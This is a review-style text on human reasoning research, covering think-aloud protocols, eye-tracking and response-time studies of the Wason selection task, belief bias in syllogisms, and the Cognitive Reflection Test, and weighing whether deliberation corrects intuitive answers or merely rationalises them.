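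The results of the second experiment fit this argument less well. Lucas had expected that people who had to decide on every card would still not think about the backs of the cards they rejected. But they mentioned those backs more than twice as often as students in the first experiment had, and the gap between chosen and rejected cards fell from 0.82 mentions to 0.30. So people did sometimes consider what might be on the back of a card and then reject it.

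The content of the remarks is also mixed evidence. When students in the first experiment mentioned the back of a card, 64% of their remarks were about the value named in the rule, such as a 3 behind the A. Almost none were about another specific value, such as a 7. Both findings fit secondary matching bias. But 35% were about the absence of the named value, such as a number that is "not a 3". On the back of the A card, such a number would prove the rule "if A, then 3" false. The second experiment found similar proportions.

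Lucas also checked whether talking had changed how people approached the task. She tracked the eyes of 31 students while they thought aloud and decided "yes" or "no" on every card. The audio recording failed, so she could analyse only the eye movements. Students again looked longer at the cards they chose (8.48 seconds) than at those they rejected (5.39 seconds), and they still favoured the cards named in the rule. Lucas took this as evidence that talking had not disturbed their reasoning. That is reasonable for the general pattern, but the gap of 3.09 seconds was almost five times as large as in the silent version of the task. Talking may therefore have exaggerated the difference in how much thought chosen and rejected cards received.

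### Equal attention, different choices

Even a large difference in attention between chosen and unchosen cards would not show that people were rationalising. Someone who chooses a card because they have found a reason to turn it over will also have spent time on it, and they will not choose cards they never considered. Comparing cards that receive equal attention is more informative.

In *Do people reason on the Wason selection task?*, Evans and Ball (2010) reanalysed the 2003 eye-tracking data. They found that people spent roughly equal time looking at each of the cards that matching bias favours, but how often they chose each card depended strongly on its logical role in the rule. They concluded that people must attend to a card to choose it, but that attention alone is not enough and reasoning also affects the choice.

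Lucas's figures show the pattern for the letter named in the rule. Turning over the A card is necessary if the rule begins "if A" and pointless if it begins "if not A". Each figure below is an average over the two rules that begin the same way.

| Experiment | "If A": chose the A | "If A": time on it | "If not A": chose the A | "If not A": time on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 1.8 s | 29% | 1.7 s |
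| 2 | 85% | 4.4 s | 23% | 5.3 s |
| 3 | 90% | 2.8 s | 39% | 2.5 s |

In the second experiment, people looked at the A slightly longer when the rule began "if not A", but chose it less than a third as often. The small difference in attention weakens one possible defence of the rationalisation theory, that the word "if" makes one letter seem relevant without any deliberation, because on Evans's original theory such cues work by directing attention.

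Reasoning can also make choices worse, as shown by how often people chose the number named in the rule. Turning over the 3 is necessary when the rule ends "then not 3" and pointless when it ends "then 3". People chose it more often when it was pointless, by 50% to 31% in the first experiment, 58% to 40% in the second and 79% to 58% in the third. Perhaps, as Wason originally supposed, some of them were looking for cards that could prove the rule true.

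Other experiments suggest that thinking changes some choices. Feeney and Handley gave people the usual rule, "if A, then 3", together with a second rule, "if L, then 3". The second rule is a reminder that a 3 may have a letter other than A behind it, and people who saw it chose the 3 less often. This suggests that they had considered the back of the card, although adding a rule also changes the task. Roberts and Newton compared people given unlimited time with people given two seconds to respond to each card. The hurried group chose slightly more of the matching number cards for some rules, so extra time seems to have helped some people reject those cards, but it did not reliably produce more logically correct choices.

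### What remains of the rationalisation claim

*Reflections on reflection* (Evans, 2019) contrasts the original theory, in which people use Type 2 processing to justify intuitive choices, with most later accounts, in which they use it to reason to a conclusion. The selection task offers evidence for both. People can readily justify a wrong answer, but the eye-tracking data are hard to explain if justification is all they do.

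Evans helped to reconcile the two in 2006 by suggesting that most people keep a card as soon as they find some way it could prove the rule true or false, and that they treat these as equally good reasons. Given "if A, then 3", a person might think that an A behind the 3 would prove the rule true, and look no further. Given "if not A, then 3", the same person may struggle to find a reason for turning over the A, and leave it. Deliberation would then affect the choice, but its standard would be too low to rule out the 3 when it is a lure. People might never consider the 7, because the rule doesn't mention it.

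Justifying a choice may also have uses that a test of logic doesn't measure. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes how people act, then make up beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often adopt them. He suggests that rationalising may pass information between different kinds of mental process. Even if he is right, such a justification can still leave a wrong answer uncorrected.

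Distinguishing reasoning from rationalisation in a think-aloud protocol requires knowing the order of events as well as how often someone mentions a card. If a person says "three", works out that the rule allows any letter on the back and drops the card, deliberation has probably corrected the choice. If they say "A and three" at once and then explain that an A behind the 3 would prove the rule, the explanation probably came too late to produce the choice, though it may have kept them from changing it.

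## Syllogisms whose conclusions people believe or disbelieve

In the selection task, researchers had to work out afterwards why people were drawn to some cards. Syllogisms give researchers more control, because they can choose a conclusion that people believe or disbelieve and see whether reasoning overrides the belief. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever both premises are true, so a valid syllogism can have false premises. Belief bias is the tendency to accept conclusions one believes and reject conclusions one disbelieves, whether or not they follow from the premises.

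Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used arguments about cigarettes, among other subjects. If no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, then some cigarettes are not addictive, because the cheap ones can't be. Most people disbelieve this conclusion, but anyone who accepts the premises has to accept it.

The same premises do not imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although people know that this is true. In a world where some cigarettes are cheap and the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes, both premises hold, yet every addictive thing is a cigarette. Someone who accepts the conclusion because they are thinking of heroin is using knowledge that isn't in the premises.

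Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises reverses which conclusion follows, so the same few words yield four kinds of problem.

| Problem | Premises | Conclusion | Answer by logic | Answer by belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap; some addictive things are | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | Yes | Yes |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are | Some cigarettes are not addictive | Yes | No |
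| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | No | Yes |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap; some addictive things are | Some cigarettes are not addictive | No | No |

Logic and belief conflict when a valid conclusion is unbelievable or an invalid one is believable. In these conflict problems, belief supplies the lure.

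### Three experiments on logic and belief

Some psychologists had argued that belief bias was weak, or that it came from misreading the premises. Revlin, for example, proposed that people who read "All A are B" often assume that all B are also A. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by using only premises with "no" and "some", which people can reverse without changing their meaning. "No cigarettes are cheap", for instance, means the same as "No cheap things are cigarettes".

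In the first experiment, 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic each judged four problems, one of each kind. The premises appeared in a passage of about 80 words, written like a newspaper article. Students said whether the conclusion necessarily followed if everything in the passage was true, then explained their answers.

The second experiment had 64 students in four groups of 16. Two groups explained their answers afterwards, as before, but one of them saw only the premises, without the passage. A third group thought aloud while solving the problems, and a fourth just answered.

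In the third experiment, 32 students each solved eight problems while thinking aloud, with firmer instructions to accept only what followed logically. The experiment also tested whether students were just matching words. In the earlier valid problems, "some" had always gone with the same term in the premise and the conclusion. The researchers removed this clue from half of the new problems, and students did just as well on them.

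| Conclusions accepted | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Both logic and belief affected the answers, and belief had more effect on invalid problems. In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones, by 46 percentage points when the conclusion was valid and by 84 when it was invalid. Belief also had more effect on invalid problems in the other two experiments, though in the third the difference fell just short of statistical significance. On conflict problems, students in the first experiment were right 27% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 48% in the second experiment and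 43% in the third.

In the second experiment, neither thinking aloud nor removing the passage had a detectable effect on the answers. Half of the students who thought aloud accepted the valid but unbelievable conclusion, compared with about two-thirds of the silent group. For the invalid but believable conclusion, the figures were 75% and 63%. Both differences point towards more belief bias when people think aloud, but they could easily be due to chance. With only 16 people in each group, even a gap of 8 acceptances to 13 would have missed the usual threshold for significance, so the experiment rules out only a large effect.

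### What people mentioned

The researchers scored every protocol on whether the student had mentioned both premises and whether the student had mentioned anything irrelevant, either from elsewhere in the passage or from their own knowledge. For example, a student who says that nothing addictive is cheap but some cigarettes are cheap has mentioned both premises. A remark about how hard it is to give up smoking is irrelevant.

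The clearest result came from the valid but unbelievable problem. These are the counts for the 48 students in the second experiment who gave a protocol:

| Answer | Mentioned both premises | Did not mention both |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the conclusion (correct) | 24 | 5 |
| Rejected the conclusion | 1 | 18 |

By contrast, only 4 of the 29 students who accepted the conclusion mentioned irrelevant information, compared with 14 of the 19 who rejected it.

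The other experiments gave weaker results. In the first, the difference was reliable for irrelevant information but not for the premises. In the third, students who accepted the conclusion again mentioned the premises more often than those who rejected it, but the difference was not reliable. Irrelevant remarks were about equally common in both groups. Two-thirds of the protocols in the second experiment were explanations given afterwards, but the 16 students who thought aloud showed the pattern too. Five of the eight who accepted the conclusion mentioned both premises, and none of the eight who rejected it did.

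### Two readings of the same counts

Evans and colleagues pointed out that such counts fit two accounts. The students may have been rationalising their answers, as Wason and Evans had proposed in 1975 for the selection task. A student who has accepted the conclusion can find support for it in the premises, while one who has rejected it has to look elsewhere for a justification. If this is what happened, it makes sense to group the students by their answer. Of those who accepted the conclusion, 24 out of 29 (83%) mentioned both premises, compared with 1 out of 19 (5%) of those who rejected it.

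The protocols may instead show what students based their answers on, which fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people voice what they are attending to. If so, the students should be grouped by what they mentioned. Of those who mentioned both premises, 24 out of 25 (96%) accepted the conclusion, compared with 5 out of 23 (22%) of the rest. Both calculations use the same four numbers, so neither can show whether the reasons or the answer came first.

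Evans and colleagues did both calculations for all 104 students who gave protocols in the three experiments. Starting from what students mentioned gives these results:

| Conclusions accepted | By students who mentioned both premises | By students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 91% | 86% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 79% | 31% |
| Invalid, believable | 70% | 77% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 25% | 3% |

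If students really were reasoning from the premises they mentioned, it helped them much more when a valid conclusion was unbelievable than when an invalid one was believable. They usually accepted the valid conclusions, but they also accepted 70% of the invalid ones.

A few errors look like mistakes in reasoning. In the second experiment, six of the students who gave protocols accepted an invalid and unbelievable conclusion, even though relying on their beliefs would have led them to the right answer. All six had mentioned both premises, and none had mentioned anything irrelevant. The simplest explanation is that they set their beliefs aside, reasoned from the premises and made a mistake.

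As in the selection task, knowing the order of events would help distinguish the two interpretations. Researchers can also change what people consider first and see whether their answers change.

### The order in which people mentioned things

Evans and colleagues began by coding the order of students' remarks. They used only the 48 students who had thought aloud, because people who explain an answer afterwards may not follow the order in which they thought. In about 40% of these protocols, students mentioned the conclusion but no premise. In about 29% they mentioned the conclusion and then at least one premise, and in about 26% they mentioned a premise before the conclusion. The figures below show how often the students' answers agreed with belief.

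| Problem | Conclusion only | Conclusion, then premises | Premises, then conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, unbelievable | 70% | 48% | 30% |
| Invalid, believable | 73% | 78% | 54% |
| Valid, believable | 86% | 100% | 88% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98% | 97% | 81% |

Students who began with the premises showed the least belief bias on both conflict problems. Evans and colleagues concluded that students who talked only about the conclusion were mostly rationalising, while those who began with the premises were mostly reasoning. Barston, one of the three researchers, calls the approaches conclusion-based, backward and forward reasoning in a doctoral thesis, *An Investigation into Belief Biases in Reasoning* (1986).

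Backward reasoning, in which people go from the conclusion to the premises, was associated with much less belief bias when the conclusion was valid but unbelievable, but with slightly more when it was invalid but believable. People who already believe a conclusion may check the premises only to see that they don't contradict it.

The premises must have influenced even the students who talked only about the conclusion. These students rejected 98% of the unbelievable conclusions that were invalid but only 70% of those that were valid.

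In the third experiment, each student judged two valid but unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one conclusion, 9 also accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected that same conclusion, 8 accepted the other. The students therefore did not divide into consistent reasoners and consistent rationalisers. The conflict between logic and belief seems to occur within each person, with an outcome that varies from problem to problem.

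A student who finds a problem easy may both talk through the premises and get the answer right, so the starting point may not have caused the right answer.

### Putting the conclusion first

Lambell, Evans and Handley (1999), in *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, tested whether it matters if people start with the conclusion or the premises. They gave 80 students at the University of Plymouth eight syllogisms each on a computer, using the 1983 materials. Half of the students saw the conclusion before the premises, and the other half saw it after them. Within each half, some students saw everything at once, while others waited three seconds for the second part to appear.

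If starting from the conclusion causes belief bias, students who saw it first should have relied more on belief and less on logic.

| Conclusions accepted | Conclusion first | Premises first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 59% | 89% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 50% | 69% |
| Invalid, believable | 63% | 78% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 23% | 35% |

The order of premises and conclusion changed the effect of logic but not the effect of belief. With the premises first, students accepted valid conclusions more often than invalid ones by 23 percentage points. With the conclusion first, the difference was only 11 points and not reliable. Believability changed acceptance by 31 points with the premises first and 25 with the conclusion first. These two effects did not differ reliably, and the slight difference ran against the prediction. The three-second delay did not change the effect of logic or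 of belief.

The protocols had suggested that starting with the premises helps people reason and that starting with the conclusion makes them more biased. These results seem to support only the first claim. Lambell and colleagues suggest that belief bias may already have been as strong as it could get, but that is hard to reconcile with the 1983 figures, in which believability made a difference of up to 84 points.

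The improvement in logic also came mostly on problems where belief already favoured the right answer. On these, accuracy rose from 68% with the conclusion first to 77% with the premises first. On conflict problems it rose only from 43.5% to 45.5%, so reading the premises first did very little to help students resist a misleading belief.

The order in which text appears on the screen only roughly controls the order in which people think about it, though. Most of the students who thought aloud in 1983 began with the conclusion even though the passage came first, and Lambell's students could have done the same. Whether people are given a conclusion may matter more than where it appears. Morley, Evans and Handley (2004), in *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning*, found that people judging a given conclusion were affected by belief but not by how the premises arranged their terms,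 while the reverse was true when people had to produce a conclusion themselves. This suggests that people work backwards from a conclusion when they have one, although other researchers have found belief bias in conclusions that people produced themselves.

### Why belief matters more when the conclusion doesn't follow

Several explanations could account for the larger effect of belief on invalid problems, and they differ on what deliberation does. According to the selective scrutiny model, people accept a believable conclusion without checking the logic, and examine it only when they disagree with the conclusion. Evans and colleagues compared this to how people look for flaws in the methods of research whose findings they dislike.

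According to the misinterpreted necessity model, people instead try to reason first. The invalid conclusions in these experiments were all possible given the premises, but none had to be true. Someone who doesn't realise that a valid conclusion has to be true given the premises may be unable to decide by logic and fall back on belief.

The materials may also have contributed. People had rated the believable conclusions close to the top of a seven-point scale, but the unbelievable ones only about one point below the middle. The believable conclusions may therefore have encouraged acceptance more strongly than the unbelievable ones encouraged rejection.

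The order of remarks gave little support to selective scrutiny, the idea that people check the premises mainly when they disbelieve a conclusion. 31% of people went on from an unbelievable conclusion to the premises, compared with 27% for believable conclusions, a much smaller difference than selective scrutiny predicts. Barston nevertheless came to favour selective scrutiny after further experiments in which even extended instruction about logical necessity did not remove the pattern.

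Evans later proposed the selective processing model, a default-interventionist account. According to Stupple and Ball's *Belief–logic conflict resolution in syllogistic reasoning* (2008), the intuitive answer in this model is to accept a believable conclusion and reject an unbelievable one. If deliberation intervenes, people try to imagine just one situation in which the premises are true. They look for one that fits the conclusion if it is believable, or one that refutes it if it is unbelievable.

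The cigarettes example shows how this search could produce the results:

- **Invalid, believable.** The person wants to confirm that some addictive things are not cigarettes. They imagine expensive whisky, which fits both the premises and the conclusion, and they stop there. They never imagine the world in which only cigarettes are addictive.
- **Invalid, unbelievable.** The person wants to refute the claim that some cigarettes are not addictive. They imagine that every cigarette is expensive and addictive, and that coffee is addictive but cheap. The premises hold and the conclusion is false, so they correctly reject it.
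- **Valid, unbelievable.** The person again tries to imagine that every cigarette is addictive. But some cigarettes are cheap, and nothing cheap is addictive, so the attempt fails. If they notice this, they accept the conclusion.

On this model, deliberation can correct an answer based on belief, but only when the person looks for a counterexample. When the conclusion is believable, deliberation tends to produce a plausible reason for keeping a wrong answer. That would explain why mentioning the premises did so little to stop students from accepting believable but invalid conclusions.

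Studies that limit time have had mixed results. Stupple and Ball note that when Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) made people respond quickly, they showed more belief bias and answered less logically, as the model predicts. But Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite a 2009 study in which showing problems for less time did not increase belief bias.

Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) raised the more basic objection that belief might make people readier to say "yes" without affecting how well they reason. Two people can be equally good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones even if one is more reluctant to accept any argument. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT Model of Belief Bias*, measured accuracy separately from readiness to accept and found that believability affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. The objection may therefore hold for simple syllogisms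 without explaining all belief bias.

### How long people look at the premises

Inspection times provide a test that doesn't depend on what people say. Ball and Quayle (1999), in *The Effects of Belief and Logic in Syllogistic Reasoning*, tracked the eyes of 20 students at the University of Derby and obtained usable recordings from 17. Students looked at the premises of invalid problems for longer after seeing the conclusion than before, while for valid problems they looked longer before seeing it, by a smaller margin. The conclusion's believability had no such effect.

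Ball and Quayle argued that this result would be unexpected if people used the conclusion-centred strategies seen in the 1983 protocols. They suspected that people stop talking when a problem becomes demanding, so the strategies may be an artefact of thinking aloud. Such omissions could well explain why so many protocols never mention a premise, but they don't easily explain why students who began with the premises gave more logical answers, unless the students who found a problem hard both stopped talking and relied on belief. Ball and Quayle also didn't record anyone thinking aloud, so they couldn't check whether people who mentioned only the conclusion were looking at the premises.

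Another weakness of their comparison is that the valid problems put the "some" premise first and the invalid ones put the "no" premise first, so the wording could have affected how long people looked. In *Effects of belief and logic on syllogistic reasoning* (2006), Ball, Phillips and colleagues took the results of a later eye-tracking experiment as support for selective processing, but Stupple and Ball make the same criticism of that experiment.

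Stupple and Ball removed this confound. They gave 48 students 16 problems each on a computer that hid the premises and the conclusion until the student clicked on them. If people scrutinise only conclusions they disbelieve, they should spend longer on the premises when the conclusion is unbelievable. The selective processing model predicts no such difference, because in that model people are as likely to deliberate about a believable conclusion as an unbelievable one.

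Parallel-process models, in which intuitive and deliberate processing start together, predict that people will spend longer on the premises whenever logic and belief disagree. People should notice that the two processes give different answers and need extra time to resolve the conflict.

Students spent longer on the premises of conflict problems. Believability alone made no reliable difference, which counts against selective scrutiny, although a null result is fairly weak evidence. Stupple and Ball considered a parallel-process model the strongest candidate, but their results support it less firmly than this judgment implies. Students reliably spent longer on the premises of valid conclusions when those conclusions were unbelievable. For invalid conclusions, the premises of believable ones took longer, as the model predicts, but the difference was not reliable.

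The selective processing model could explain the longer times for valid but unbelievable conclusions, since a person may take a while to give up looking for a counterexample that doesn't exist. It less easily explains the times for invalid but believable conclusions. Under the model, people should quickly find a situation that fits the conclusion, but they looked at the premises for longer than when a believable conclusion was valid.

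The parallel-process model also needs an extra assumption. If the intuitive answer is ready first, something has to make people wait for the slower one, or they would always answer according to their beliefs.

Later experiments also found that conflict slows people down. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, Robison and Unsworth (2016) found that 157 participants answered conflict problems more slowly and less accurately. *Eye movements, pupil dilation and conflict detection in reasoning* reports that conflict affected response times, gaze shifts and pupil size, even when people only had to judge whether a conclusion was believable. Logic can apparently interfere with a judgement that doesn't require it, which is difficult to explain if people consider validity only after deciding to check an intuitive answer.

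The slowing varies between people. In *When logic and belief collide*, Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011) divided people into three groups by how often they gave the logical answer. The least logical group showed strong belief bias and answered quickly. The middle group was slower and moderately biased. The most logical group showed little bias and took longer, especially over conclusions that were believable but invalid. Stupple and colleagues read this as support for a slightly amended version of the selective processing model.

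We would expect this extra time if the most logical people were stopping themselves from accepting conclusions merely for being true. But the researchers sorted people by their answers, so we can't conclude from the times that thinking longer produced the better answers.

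## Where correct answers begin on the arithmetical Cognitive Reflection Test

Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) has three questions, starting with the bat-and-ball problem, and each has a lure, an intuitive but wrong answer. Researchers who use the test often treat a person's answer as a sign of whether they deliberated. That is reasonable only if people who answer correctly usually think of the lure first and then reject it.

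In one problem, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the test-taker has to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The intuitive but wrong answer is 100 minutes, which continues the pattern of matching numbers. Each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so 100 machines working at the same time make 100 widgets in 5 minutes.

The other is about a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How long does it take to cover half the lake? The answer is 47 days, because the patch doubles on the last day and so covers half the lake the day before. The lure is 24 days, half of 48.

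Frederick collected answers from 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates, in 35 studies that began in January 2003. He told them only that the problems varied in difficulty and to answer as many as they could. Of the whole group, 17% got all three problems right and 33% got none. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 48% got all three right, compared with 5% at the University of Toledo. The bat-and-ball problem seems to be the hardest. A meta-analysis of 118 studies, cited in the blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, found that 32% of people solved it, compared with 40% for the widgets problem and 48% for the lily pads problem.

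The usual score is the number of correct answers, from 0 to 3. Under the standard interpretation, correct answers are reflective and lured answers are unreflective, which leaves other wrong answers, such as 20 days for the lily pads, unclassified.

### Evidence that the lure comes first

Frederick gave several reasons, of varying strength, for thinking that the lure comes to mind first, even for people who go on to solve the problem.

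The lures are the most common wrong answers. In *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, 68.1% of people answered the bat-and-ball problem by saying that the ball cost 10 cents, and only 2.3% gave some other wrong answer. People who get the problem wrong are clearly drawn strongly to 10 cents by the numbers in it. Those who gave the correct answer, 5 cents, may not have felt the same pull.

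Frederick found more direct evidence in people's margin notes, where they often crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents but never the other way around. Introspection and verbal reports also suggested that solvers often considered the lure first. However, "often" is not a count, and anyone who went straight to 5 cents would have had nothing to cross out.

Frederick also asked people to estimate how many others would solve the bat-and-ball problem. Those who answered 10 cents estimated 92%, while those who answered 5 cents estimated 62%. He presumed that the second group had mentally crossed out 10 cents and knew that not everyone would do the same. But someone who had to set up an equation might also judge the problem harder than someone who answered at once, even if they had never thought of 10 cents.

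Finally, people do much better on a similar problem with less convenient numbers, in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. Subtracting the extra 13 cents leaves 24, and half of that is 12 cents for the bagel. The same steps solve the bat-and-ball problem, so presumably some of the people who answer 10 cents could do the arithmetic it requires. This is good evidence that the lure causes errors, but weaker evidence about how the successful solvers began.

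### How people began

Szaszi, Szollosi and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive reflection test revisited*, analysed think-aloud protocols from people solving the CRT. They classified correct answers by how the person had started, and wrong answers by whether the person had reconsidered. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* lists their categories with an example of each, which the table paraphrases.

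| Final answer | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct start | Recognises an equation, and calls the ball x and the bat x plus 1 |
| Correct | Incorrect start | Suggests 10 cents, then notices that the prices wouldn't add up to €1.10 |
| Incorrect | Reconsidered | Is unsure, restates the problem and settles on 10 cents |
| Incorrect | Did not reconsider | Announces that they are done |

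In 77% of correct responses, people started with the correct answer or with a line of thought that led to it. In the other 23%, they started with a wrong answer or line of thought and then corrected themselves, as the standard interpretation assumes solvers normally do.

The 77% of correct answers that began with a correct start may not all have been intuitive, because the example of a correct start is someone setting up an equation. Suppose one person says "five" as soon as they finish reading, and another says "call the ball x" and reaches 5 cents half a minute later. Both count towards the 77%. The first may have had a correct intuition, but the second deliberated from the start, without first proposing a wrong answer. The share of correct answers that were intuitive could therefore be far below 77%.

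Byrd and colleagues obscure this when they summarize the result. They report that 77% of correct responses started with the correct answer, but don't mention the lines of thought that led to it.

Even so, the finding doesn't fit the default-interventionist account well. People who start with an equation are deliberating, but their deliberation doesn't seem to correct anything. But they may have thought of 10 cents without saying so, and that answer may have made them suspicious enough to use algebra. The 23% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an exact count of the solvers who had to reject the lure.

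Szaszi and colleagues also found that 39% of the people who answered incorrectly had reflected on their first response. The rest had not, so the standard interpretation still describes most errors.

Reconsidering may not involve much deliberation, however. The person in the example goes back over the two conditions, that the items cost €1.10 together and that the bat costs €1 more than the ball, and then repeats the answer of 10 cents. This could be an honest attempt by someone who doesn't know how to combine the conditions, or a brief search for reassurance.

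### Whether solvers know the wrong answer too

If solvers silently reject the lure, they should still know about it afterwards. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013), in *The Metacognitive Advantage of Deliberative Thinkers*, expected this for the same reason the default-interventionist account gives. Someone who reaches 5 cents after first thinking of 10 cents has seen both answers, unlike someone who stops at 10 cents.

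In their first study, 86 undergraduates at Indiana University took the CRT on paper and estimated how well they and others had done. They then saw the three problems again and guessed what most participants had answered. The main analysis compared 14 students who had solved every problem with 29 who had given the lure every time.

Depending on the problem, between 61.5% and 85.7% of the successful students guessed that most others had given the lure. Nearly all of the lured students (at least 96.4%) also thought that most others had answered as they had. They were right about that, but they believed that most people had solved all three problems, when only 18.9% had. They overestimated their own percentile rank by about 49 points, while the successful students' estimates were roughly accurate.

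These results show that most successful students could identify the lure, but they don't show when the students first thought of it. The researchers asked about other people's answers only after the students had finished the test. A student who had begun with an equation could have looked at the problem again, wondered what would trip people up, and only then noticed 10 cents. The results are therefore compatible with Szaszi's finding that most correct answers began correctly. With only 14 successful students, the percentages are also imprecise.

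The evidence about the lured students is more convincing. Someone who doubted 10 cents might still guess that most people had given it, but would be less likely to think that most people had answered correctly. As a group, these students seem to have believed the lures were correct. Some may still have reconsidered, since a person can check a wrong answer badly and still believe it is right.

### How long people took

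If people fail the CRT because they are unwilling to think, their wrong answers should be quick and other people's right answers slow. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, tested this with 391 undergraduates at Lancaster University and the University of Derby, after replacing anyone who already knew the test. A computer presented the problems one at a time in random order and recorded how long each student took to submit an answer after the problem appeared.

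Students who took longer in total tended to get more answers right, but the correlation was only 0.18, so differences in time accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores.

The researchers also compared times for correct answers, lures and other wrong answers. The table shows how many students gave each kind of answer and their median time.

| Problem | Correct | Lure | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
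| Bat and ball | 117 students, 35.0 s | 259 students, 19.4 s | 15 students, 27.3 s |
| Widgets | 119 students, 28.8 s | 209 students, 24.3 s | 63 students, 34.3 s |
| Lily pads | 163 students, 28.2 s | 179 students, 25.0 s | 49 students, 50.6 s |

On the bat-and-ball problem, correct answers took almost 16 seconds longer than lure answers, as the theory predicts. On the other two problems, they took only 3 to 5 seconds longer, which could easily be due to chance. Since these differences were also in the predicted direction, there may be a small real difference, but it is much smaller than the one for the bat-and-ball problem.

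The lily pad problem fits the theory worst. When the researchers used the times for all three problems to predict overall scores, students who took longer on the lily pad problem tended to score lower. The slowest students on this problem were those who answered neither 47 nor 24. They may have tried to calculate the patch's growth day by day, when they only needed to notice that it was half its final size one day before the end. Stupple and colleagues suggest that this is an insight problem, and they call people who put a lot of effort into the wrong method "cognitive wastrels", as opposed to cognitive misers.

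They also question whether the three problems measure the same thing. The test's internal consistency, which is how closely people's results on one problem track their results on the others, was 0.47, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. The total score may therefore combine different abilities.

Stupple and colleagues had suggested in advance three reasons why longer response times might not go with greater accuracy. Some people may think hard but lack the mindware to find the answer, some may be good enough with numbers to solve the problems quickly, and others may spend their time rationalising the lure. All three would weaken the correlation, and researchers can't distinguish them from response times alone.

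Response time also cannot show whether a correct answer replaced an earlier wrong one. The longer times for correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem therefore fit both Frederick's view of how solvers begin and Szaszi's protocols. The longer times do suggest that solving this problem usually takes some work, which makes it less likely that most of the 77% were instant intuitions, although Szaszi's participants were a different group.

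The times for the lures are also ambiguous. Stupple and colleagues argue that people who spend 19 to 25 seconds on a problem before giving the lure are hardly being miserly. They cite De Neys, Rossi and Houdé's finding that people who answer 10 cents have reduced confidence in it, and suggest that people may spend the time on a doubt they can't resolve. But those seconds also include reading the question, typing a number and clicking a button. Without times for similar problems that have no lure, it is hard to tell how long people spent thinking. The median may also hide a mixture of students who gave the first number they thought of and students who struggled.

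### Missing knowledge and numeracy

Szaszi and colleagues concluded that a lack of relevant knowledge is a prominent cause of errors on the CRT. This would explain why people can reconsider an answer and still get it wrong, and why some of the slowest people in Stupple's study did badly.

For the bat-and-ball problem, the missing knowledge might be that the two conditions together allow only one price for the ball. It can't simply be how to subtract, which almost every adult can do. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes two readers who commented on an online article about a similar problem and couldn't see why the ball had to cost 5 cents. One thought it could cost 3 or 4 cents, because the bat would still cost more than a dollar. These readers treated "a dollar more than the ball" as a loose requirement.

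Other readers solved the problem without much algebra. One tried different prices. If the ball costs 2 cents, the bat costs 102 and the total is 104 cents, which is too low. If the ball costs 6 cents, the total is 112, which is too high, so the ball must cost 5. Another reader set aside the extra dollar and divided the remaining 10 cents equally between the bat and the ball. These readers were discussing a known answer, so their comments illustrate what solvers need to understand but don't show how many people lack that understanding.

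Frederick gave knowledge a much smaller role. He wrote that catching the error in the bat-and-ball problem is "tantamount to solving" it, because nearly everyone who avoids 10 cents gives the right answer. Stupple's figures bear him out on this problem but less well on the other two:

- Bat and ball: 117 of the 132 students who avoided the lure were right (89%).
- Widgets: 119 of 182 were right (65%).
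- Lily pads: 163 of 212 were right (77%).

Even the 89% is less reassuring than it looks, because the calculation leaves out some of the people who caught the error but couldn't solve the problem. Someone who suspects that 10 cents is wrong, finds nothing better and writes it down anyway is counted as having been lured.

Many errors on the bat-and-ball problem must depend on the lure of the intuitive answer, because people do much better on the banana-and-bagel problem, which has the same structure. If a lack of knowledge explained every failure, they should do equally badly on both. The two explanations can also work together, because a person with a shaky grasp of the method has less reason to abandon an answer that seems obvious.

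Attempts to slow people down also suggest that extra time isn't enough without ability. Stupple and colleagues describe experiments in which Thompson and colleagues made the CRT harder to read. People took longer but generally didn't get more answers right. In two of the experiments, only people with high scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, seemed to benefit. Meyer and colleagues are more cautious about this evidence.

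Numeracy, or skill with numbers, is the most obvious kind of knowledge for the CRT to measure, since all three questions involve arithmetic. But Toplak, West and Stanovich once maintained that the test certainly did not predict performance on other reasoning tasks by detecting gaps in knowledge. They later acknowledged that the CRT depends at least moderately on mindware, and that some people find the bat-and-ball problem easier because they calculate automatically.

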